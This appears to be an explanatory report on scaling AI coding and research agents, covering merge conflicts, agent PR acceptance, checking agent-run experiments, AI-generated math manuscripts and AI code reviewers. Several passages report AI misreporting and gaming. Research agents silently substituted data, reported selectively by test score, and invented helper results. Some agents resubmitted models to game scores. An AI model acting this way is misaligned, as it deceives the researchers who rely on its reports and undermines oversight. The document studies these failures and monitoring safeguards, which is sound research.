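*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes textual, build and semantic conflicts. A textual conflict occurs when two changes edit the same lines, or when one edits a file that the other deletes. Git, the version-tracking program, can't combine such changes automatically. In a build conflict, Git combines the changes but the result does not compile or fails automatic analysis, for example because one change adds a required input to a function while the other calls it without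 that input.

A semantic conflict is harder to notice because the combined program still runs. Suppose one agent changes the training script to report its error as a percentage instead of a fraction, and another adds a rule that stops training when the error falls below 0.05, meaning 5%. Each change passes its tests alone. After both merge, training stops only when the error falls below 0.05%, which may never happen. Rerunning the tests helps only if one of them covers the stopping rule, so the person merging the changes needs to know what each was meant to do.

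The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of open changes, because *n* changes form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If 3% of pairs conflict, 5 open changes (10 pairs) produce 0.3 conflicts on average, and 20 open changes (190 pairs) produce 5.7. If a person needs 10 minutes to settle each conflict, the average total time rises from 3 minutes to 57.

The real rate may be much higher than 3%. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 agent PRs from 2,807 popular GitHub projects and found that 79% were open at the same time as another agent PR in the same project. They then tried merging one such pair from each of several hundred projects. Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. About 42% of the conflicts were over whole files, such as when one agent edited a file that another had deleted.

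At a conflict rate of 19.8% and 10 minutes per conflict, each additional open change would add about one minute to the human time that every change needs. This happens to equal the switching time assumed earlier, at which twelve agents produced no more than three. The estimate is probably too high for textual conflicts, because one edit may settle several of them and a person may close one of two competing PRs instead of reconciling them. An agent can also resolve a conflict and leave the person only the result to review. But the estimate leaves out build and semantic conflicts, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent handling conflicts.

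Large changes conflict more often. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 unmerged pull requests from agents and found that 27.7% conflicted with the shared code. About 10% of pull requests that changed around 2 lines had conflicts, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed around 25. A typical conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

The shared code had often changed while these PRs were waiting, so the delay may have caused the conflicts rather than the other way around. The study also leaves out merged PRs, whose authors may already have resolved any conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier work in which merge conflicts explained just over 1% of rejected agent PRs. They also cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, so conflicts were common before agents too.

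### How many agents' PRs are merged

Estimates of how often projects accept agents' PRs vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 83.8% of agent PRs were merged, compared with 91.0% of human PRs. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 61% for 11,048 closed agent PRs in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had closed 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents without merging them.

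The type of project accounts for some of this variation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. Projects with no earlier PRs from the agent accepted 37% of its attempts, while those that had already merged at least 20 accepted 70%. Experienced users may give agents better instructions, or agents may suit some projects better. But among PRs by GitHub's Copilot agent that people merged or rejected without a written comment, the merged and rejected PRs were similar in size and description. The clearest difference was that the merged PRs came from projects that accepted more agent PRs overall. An acceptance rate therefore reflects the project's habits as well as the quality of the code.

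Many agent PRs are rejected for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manual study of rejected agent PRs, which found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed builds or tests. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, poor design, needless complexity and bugs together accounted for only 4.4% of rejections. But *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites a study in which faulty behaviour was the main problem among rejected PRs that had review comments. Reviewers may often abandon a PR before anyone finds out whether its code works.

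Agents work on branches, separate lines of development that stay outside the shared code until someone merges them. Commits, test runs and open PRs can increase on these branches without a matching rise in merged work. The CircleCI figures mentioned earlier fit this pattern, with many more automatic jobs overall but fewer completed on the median team's main branch. The number of merged changes is therefore a better measure of whether extra agents are helping.

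As in the fan-out example, rejected PRs also take review time. If each PR takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers spend about 18 minutes for each one merged at an acceptance rate of 83.8%, and about 24 minutes at 61%. If they leave the unmerged PRs unread, the figure stays closer to 15 minutes, but a low acceptance rate may then mean that they had too little time to review the work.

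## Checking research results produced by agents

The flawed training script described earlier ran without errors and passed its tests, and the agent reported that a gentle start to training lowered the model's error by 1%. If a billing script had contained the same kind of mistake, somebody would probably have complained. A wrong number in a research table or graph has no customers to notice it, and nobody knows beforehand what the number should be, since the researcher ran the experiment to find out.

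Many mistakes, such as letting test examples leak into the training data, make a result look better. Researchers are more likely to search for a bug when a score disappoints them, so errors that raise the score tend to go unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues note that if a flaw in AI research affects a trained model, nobody may ever detect it, and fixing it requires retraining the model.

### Common errors and their signs

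| Error | What happens | Where a reviewer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | Test examples influence the training | The same examples in both sets, or a score that is too good to be possible |
| Weak baseline | The new method gets more tuning or computing power than the method it is compared with | Unequal budgets, or a baseline score below the published one |
| Faulty metric | The score does not measure what the researcher asked about | A different metric from the one in the instruction, or different scoring for each method |
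| Silent substitution | The agent uses other data or another model and doesn't report it | Example counts and model names in the logs |
| Selective reporting | The report includes only the runs that went well | More runs in the logs than in the report |
| Conclusion beyond the evidence | A few cases support a general claim | A claim about cases that the agent never tested |

The error in the training script, which measured one kind of job more often than the other, was a faulty metric.

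Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for several of these errors in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out a whole machine-learning project and write a paper about it. They invented a task that the systems could not have encountered before, in which a model must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

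To detect whether agents had trained on test data, one study reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that has learned the rule perfectly then scores only 80% or 70%, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with new data of its own, rather than training on the test data, and its papers did not always disclose the replacement. Agent Laboratory made a similar substitution in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. One of those papers reported a score of 66%, which is below the 70% ceiling, so a reviewer could not have detected the substitution from the score.

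Luo and colleagues also offered the systems two equally good metrics. With one metric listed first in the instruction, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, but when the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures, such as the training loss, instead of either metric in 16 of 40 runs. The systems did not seem to pick whichever metric made their results look better, but someone reading a system's paper would not know that the metric had changed.

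Luo and colleagues found stronger evidence of selective reporting. Researchers normally choose between versions of a model by their scores on separate validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 82% of the time before the swap and 31.5% of the time afterwards. In 49% of trials after the swap, it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which it had never chosen before. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. A system that chooses by test score will report scores that overstate how well its method works, even if every number in its paper is accurate.

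### Reading the logs as well as the paper

Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model could find such errors. For each of four types of error, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. When the model saw only the finished paper, it classified 51% of the projects correctly, which is about chance. When it also saw the code and the logs of every step, it classified 74% correctly. Accuracy rose most for leaked data, from 45.5% to 80%.

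These figures come from an AI model that was told which error to look for, and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the errors by hand. The systems they studied are also more than a year old. A human expert might notice more in a paper. But no reader can find a discarded run in a paper that doesn't mention it, so a researcher who reads only an agent's summary will miss some errors however carefully she reads. A reviewer who has the logs can still be wrong, since even with full access the model missed 22% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones.

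### What experts found in six days of agent research

Newer agents make fewer crude substitutions when given time and clear rules, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

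The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with practical matters, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the persona project, the agent's main claim relied on a weak baseline. An AI reviewer rejected the draft and asked for stronger experiments. When the agent then gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, the claim turned out to be false.

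The agent on the other project tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Each experiment may have been sound, but together they did not cover enough cases to support the conclusion. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only if she knows which other signals someone might reasonably have tried, because testing the code won't reveal it.

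Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. The errors were honest mistakes of judgment, and assessing them took unusually well-prepared reviewers. The authors had spent months on the same questions. In-depth reviews take days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. The writing also made reviewing harder, and one reviewer described a paper as so "dense and heavily hedged" that it often obscured what the agent had done.

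Ordinary peer review would have been quicker but much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers repeated the project on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents get research wrong, but the study is good evidence that competent engineering does not guarantee a sound conclusion.

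### How parallel runs multiply false findings

Some false results arise by chance, even when the agents make no mistakes. Suppose a researcher's agents test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Their experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time (80% power), and when there is no effect, they still seem to find one 5% of the time. On average, the agents report 8 true findings (80% of 10) and 4.5 false ones (5% of 90), so 36% of their positive results are wrong.

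In general, if a share *h* of the hypotheses is true, the power is *p* and the false-positive rate is *a*, the share of positive results that are false is

*a*(1 − *h*)/(*a*(1 − *h*) + *ph*)

Running more agents does not change this share if the hypotheses are equally promising, but it does increase the number of false findings. A researcher who tests 10 such hypotheses a year gets a false positive about once every two years, while one who tests 100 gets four or five a year. Because agents make experiments easier to run, she may also start testing less likely ideas. If only 2 of the 100 hypotheses are true, the agents report an average of 1.6 true findings and 4.9 false ones, so about 75% of the positive results are wrong.

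The best result from several runs is even less trustworthy. If there is no effect and each run has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of five independent runs seems to find an effect is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The table uses the earlier case, in which 10 of 100 hypotheses are true.

| What the researcher accepts | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
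| A positive result from a single run | 8.0 | 4.5 | 36% |
| A positive result from any of five runs | 10.0 | 20.4 | 67% |
| A positive result that a second run confirms | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |

Extra runs can double the share of false findings if the researcher uses them to search for a success, or nearly eliminate false findings if she uses them to confirm one. Confirmation also takes fewer runs, because only the 12 or 13 positive results need a second run, but it loses 1.6 true findings.

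A second run protects only against chance, not against a bias that every repeat shares, like the one in the training script.

### Scoring more methods than a person can inspect

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small model, spent about 30 minutes on each training job and received a score for the result. In total, the agents produced 1,601 methods to select from, far more than a person could check by rerunning them.

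The score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, it has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not do well by improving the model on only one. They also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

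Several of their precautions guard against errors described above. The agents never saw the test examples, and an AI monitor read the code to check for benchmark data. Before each training job, the agent had to write a short paper about the method. It couldn't change the paper once the results came in, which prevented it from inventing a new rationale. The monitor also checked that the paper matched the code.

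Finally, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. After using this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they no longer treated it as an independent test, so they tested the chosen methods on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untreated model in almost every comparison.

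For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' best method with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents won every time. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest score overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best one would look about 5 points better than it was.

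Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for breaking the rules. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for its behaviour.

People did not have to inspect every method because they had put their effort into choosing and validating the benchmarks. This works only when a benchmark measures what the researcher wants. A method may have damaged abilities that the three capability tests don't cover, and a flaw in a benchmark would affect the score of every method the agents tested with it.

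### When later runs build on an error

In the same study, the agents posted each result to a shared forum together with its code, so that others could extend it. In one experiment on flattery, agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. This difference suggests that sharing helps, though each condition was run only once. Sharing also gives every agent a copy of any mistake in the code.

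The more findings an experiment relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If 36% of accepted findings are false and the errors are independent, three findings are all true only 26% of the time (0.64³). If a second run has confirmed each finding, all three are true about 90% of the time.

An accepted error can also become harder to discover. Suppose the researcher believes the 1% improvement and makes the gentle start the standard setting. Later agents use it in every job and have no reason to compare it with the old start again. If she finds the mistake six months later, she has to work out which experiments depended on it.

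Checking results before passing them on helps catch errors. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the main agent delegated tasks to helper agents, which invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five errors before they reached the final papers.

### 722 manuscripts and too few referees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

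If one expert needed two weeks to check each family, checking them all would take more than 14 years. Mathematicians can share the work, but often only a few know a given problem well enough to judge a proof. Two weeks may be too low an estimate, since major results typically require months or years of review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

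Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had carefully read most of the others.

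The number of attempts matters for proofs as well as for experiments. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300, produces convincing but wrong proofs for 1,000 and gives up on the rest. If the checks before publication miss 5% of the wrong proofs, 50 of the 350 published results are wrong, or one in seven. When OpenAI released ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it did not disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve. OpenAI gave the number of attempts in October. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

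OpenAI also took on less of the checking in October than in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts for the ten August results and took responsibility for their correctness. Infobae reports that the company describes the 722 October manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some may contain errors. Readers therefore have to do much of the checking that authors normally do before they submit a paper.

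Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

By late November there was still no overall verdict. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He said the result had simplified his own work, but nobody had yet verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. The same page reports that researchers had verified another AI-assisted proof, of the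 Riemann hypothesis, about a week after a mathematician at Anthropic announced it. If that is right, experts can check a single famous result quickly when they give it their full attention, but they can't do that for 372 families at once.

OpenAI has handled one later result more cautiously. In October it announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof keeps a possible error from spreading, but it prevents other experts from helping with the review.

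### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians, unlike most experimental researchers, can write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and accepted rules. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have such a proof, so nobody needs to search hundreds of pages for a sign error in those results.

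A person still has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the statement in the paper. The two can differ in small ways. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formal statement that uses this subtraction may be true while the ordinary version is false, and Lean will accept the proof without warning.

The mismatch was larger for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times article. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. So the result may well be right, but the Lean proof does not verify the argument in the paper.

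Lean can't determine whether a result is new, either. In 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, and the website that listed the problems as open had missed them, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A later result by OpenAI's Astra model was new, but Scientific American reports that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI's first announcement did not seem to take those papers into account, and it took specialists to recognise the connection.

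A reviewer with a Lean proof can skip the steps of the argument and concentrate on the definitions, the exact statement and the earlier literature. She may have to read only a few pages instead of several hundred. But she will not understand why the result is true unless she reads the argument, and she may need that understanding to use its ideas elsewhere.

### A checking order for one experiment

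No comparable tool exists for an experiment like the one on the gentle start, because the result depends on data and measurements as well as logic. The checks below begin with repeating the experiment, which can run while the researcher does the other checks. The quickest checks come next, since she can stop as soon as one fails. The times are rough estimates for a small experiment with complete logs.

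| Check | Person's minutes |
|---|---|
| Start a repeat with new random seeds, and with new test data if there is any | 5 |
| Compare the report with the instruction: the question, data, model and metric | 5 |
| Count all the runs in the logs, including those the agent abandoned | 5 |
| Trace the main number back from the report to the logs and the code | 15 |
| Count the test examples and search for them in the training data | 10 |
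| Check that the baseline had the same tuning and computing budget | 10 |
| Compare the difference with the scatter among repeats, including the new ones | 5 |
| Cut the conclusion down to the cases that the agent tested | 5 |
| Total | 60 |

The gentle-start result would pass the first three checks, because the data and model are the ones the researcher specified and the logs contain the six jobs she expected. She would find the mistake at the fourth check, when she traced the 1% back to the code.

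If the agent can't supply complete logs, the researcher can't do the third or fourth check properly, and rerunning the experiment may be quicker than reconstructing what happened. She therefore saves time by asking for a record of every run when she first instructs the agent.

In the earlier example, she spent 30 minutes on testing and checking the comparison. If this hour replaces those 30 minutes and the rest of the work is unchanged, each run takes 105 minutes of her time instead of 75, so she can complete four runs in an eight-hour day instead of six.

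## Handing part of the review to AI reviewers

A person takes about an hour to check one small experiment and spends much of that time reading code and logs, which an AI system can also do. Many teams have already handed part of this work to AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by April 2026.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

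Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on pull requests from real projects. The AI reviewer received the pull request's title and description, the changed lines and a copy of the whole project. It could search the project and run code, although even the best model, Claude Opus 5, ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. It returned its findings in order of severity. Each Claude Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

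On GitHub, AI reviewers usually comment on specific lines, often with replacement code that the author can accept. They seldom decide whether a PR can be merged. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 PRs in projects that use coding agents and found that when only AI systems reviewed a PR, they left comments but never approved it or formally requested changes. Some teams do allow automatic approval.

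A team can use an AI reviewer to explain a change to a person, to find defects for a person to judge, or to approve changes on its own. If the AI explains a change wrongly or misses a defect, someone who reads the code may still notice. If it approves a faulty change on its own, the fault goes straight into the shared code. Explanation is the most common use at the company Newman and colleagues surveyed. Of the respondents who described how they use AI for review, 79% used it to understand pull requests, 46% had it draft comments and chose which to post, and 23% let it post comments unchecked.

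### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a human-confirmed bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 listed it among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier.

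Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add to a human review. Yang and colleagues calculate that the two together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs, which is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes that people would read just as closely if they knew an AI had already reviewed the code.

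Other tests give much lower figures. In two very large private projects, Yang and colleagues' AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse, partly because more of the bugs depended on code outside the changed lines. In *CR-Bench-v2*, by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), the strongest systems found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models detected more than 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. The benchmarks use different models and count different things. Human reviewers also raise matters of taste, which an AI reviewer may reasonably ignore. To know its own catch rate, a team has to measure it on its own code.

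AI reviewers do worst when a review requires knowing what the team intended. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell agents how to work in a project. Two AI reviewers that wrote substantial comments raised only 3 to 4% of the concerns that people raised. One of them praised a file for correctly describing the folders, though a person had objected that one of those folders did not exist.

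AI reviews of research papers have been better received. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence used an AI system to review its submissions, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. That preference doesn't establish that the reviews were correct, and an AI reviewer that reads only the paper can't find errors that appear only in the logs.

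### How much of the output is noise

A catch rate doesn't measure false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, found that AI reviewers designed to find every hidden issue can report so many spurious ones that the real issues are hard to pick out.

Many false alarms describe real defects, though. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) looked at 27 cases in which Claude models rejected a correct change. Only one rejection rested on a defect that did not occur. In 18 cases, the model named a real defect that the project's official fix also had. Such findings are true but give no reason to reject the change, and someone has to spend time working that out.

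*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 278,790 review conversations mentioned earlier, from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. But the AI reviewers made far more suggestions, so developers adopted almost the same number from each group.

| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
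|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted (approximate) | 14,600 | 14,500 |
| Not adopted (approximate) | 73,400 | 11,200 |

Developers adopted about one in six AI suggestions. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply and found that 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had been right that something was wrong.

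In the study by Chowdhury and colleagues, 45.2% of PRs with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Of the 98 PRs in the AI-only group that closed without merging, about 60% had mostly noisy comments, meaning that fewer than a third of the comments on each PR contained keywords for serious problems such as crashes or security flaws.

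These results are weak evidence that noise made people abandon the PRs. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure noise in the AI-only PRs that merged, where it may have been just as high. They also counted useful comments as noise if they contained none of the keywords. People may instead have abandoned the PRs because nobody was interested in them, which would also explain why only an AI reviewer commented.

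Few experiments compare people working with and without an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but did not find additional serious issues or save time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company where developers acted on many of the AI reviewer's comments, yet pull requests took longer to close on average.

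### Faster reviews and no relief

Newman and colleagues' respondents were much more positive. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had worsened it, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. But none of the four measures of AI use and exposure that Newman and colleagues examined was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of PRs. People who personally used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not.

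Both results can hold if the number of PRs grows faster than the time per review falls. Suppose a reviewer used to handle 16 PRs a day at 15 minutes each, which took four hours. AI cuts each review by 20%, to 12 minutes, but her colleagues' agents raise the number of PRs to 24, so she now spends 4.8 hours a day on review.

Overloaded reviewers are also the most likely to adopt the tools. Suppose she has a colleague who receives only 10 PRs a day and reviews them without AI in 2.5 hours. In a survey, she would report more trouble keeping up than her colleague, even though AI saves her 1.2 hours a day. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees wrote his own review agent because he realised he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. The survey also had few non-users for comparison, since 82% of respondents had personally used AI for review.

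Reviewers may spend some of the time they save on checking the AI reviewer's output. Of the respondents who saw AI comments on PRs they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. Respondents also reported problems at least half the time: 54% said AI comments missed important issues, 53% said they were too long or complicated, and 46% worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. The gains in speed and quality are self-reported, and the controlled study of expert developers did not confirm them.

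### Errors that the author and the reviewer share

Suppose an agent makes 20 faulty changes and an AI reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving 6. Now suppose 10 of the 20 faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares with the agent, so it can't detect them. If it catches 70% of the other 10, it misses 13 faults in total. Its catch rate on this agent's work is then 35%, even if it scored 70% on a benchmark of bugs made by other authors.

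A second AI reviewer helps only as far as its blind spots differ from the first one's. In the table, the second reviewer also catches 70% of the faults it can detect, and its misses among those faults are independent of the first reviewer's.

| Second reviewer | Faults left out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0 |
| Has the same 10 blind spots | 10.9 |
| Has 5 of the 10 | 7.4 |
| Has none of the 10 | 3.9 |

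The training script shows how such a blind spot could arise. The comment justifying the extra measurements seemed sensible to the agent that wrote it, and another copy of the same model may well accept it. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes trusted misleading comments or PR descriptions.

In Zhong and colleagues' data, which end in November 2025, AI reviewers started 928 conversations about agent-written code, only 0.3% of all conversations. In 94% of those 928, the agent was reviewing its own work. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, later collected 248,641 agent PRs with an AI review and concluded that the practice is growing but still uncommon.

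An AI reviewer can share the author's misunderstanding even when it does not favour its own work, and this is the greater danger. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents scored 117 research papers that they had written. Scores from the strictest and most lenient agents differed by 2.8 points on average, but the agents showed little tendency to favour their own papers.

One remedy is to have a different model do some of the reviewing. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a model from another developer raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather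 than a different one. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model. Song worked alone, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, so the experiment should be repeated.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a reason not to expect too much from AI reviewers. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations, in which an agent had built on a false assumption, and a correct counterpart for each. Seven models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. No model told the two apart in more than 19% of the pairs. Switching to another reviewer model does little if neither model has the information that would expose the mistake.

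Fresh context means that the reviewer starts without the conversation in which the author wrote the code. In Song's experiment, this alone made no significant difference. A fresh conversation did help the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment write better tests, but those models also hadn't seen the faulty code. What the reviewer sees may therefore matter more than whether the session is new. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study of AI code review that is consistent with this: removing misleading descriptions restored the reviewers' ability to find bugs, but warning them about the descriptions did not.

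The earlier test, written from the researcher's instruction, avoids the problem more directly. It fails on the faulty script no matter which model wrote the script or how convincing the comments are, though someone still has to think of what the test should require.

### Whether AI review lifts the limit or moves it

Monperrus proposes leaving routine changes to AI reviewers, which would call in a person when they are unsure. This would lift the limit, because AI reviewers can work in parallel and review throughput would then grow with the number of agents. The results of Yang and colleagues partly support this, because a $3 AI review caught most of the bugs that people had missed, and catch rates rose quickly within a few months. But the proposal depends on AI reviewers calling in a person when one is needed, and the lenient models in *BOBA* would have let most of the faulty changes through.

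If a person judges the AI reviewers' findings, the limit may only move to that step. The table combines Claude Opus 5's results on the open-source projects, where its reviews averaged about six findings, with an illustrative 1.5 minutes to judge each finding.

| Findings the person judges | Known bugs among them | Person's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The top one | 42% | 1.5 |
| The top three | 63% | 4.5 |
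| The top five | 72% | 7.5 |
| Up to ten | 77% | About 9 |

A person who used to spend 15 minutes on a review and now judges five findings saves time only if the AI reviewer shortens the rest of her work by more than 7.5 minutes. She could easily save that much by not reading the code, but then she would miss most of what the AI reviewer misses. Reading only the top three findings is a reasonable compromise, since the rest take as long again and add only 14 percentage points.

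An AI reviewer can also create more work for maintainers. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used GitHub's introduction of Copilot Reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment. After projects adopted it, PR submissions rose sharply and maintainers had more to review. People's PRs merged faster, but those from automatic accounts took longer. Later, people submitted fewer PRs, while the increase from automatic accounts lasted. This is the best evidence that faster review can leave maintainers with more work. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because most of the automatic accounts followed fixed rules, for example to make routine updates.

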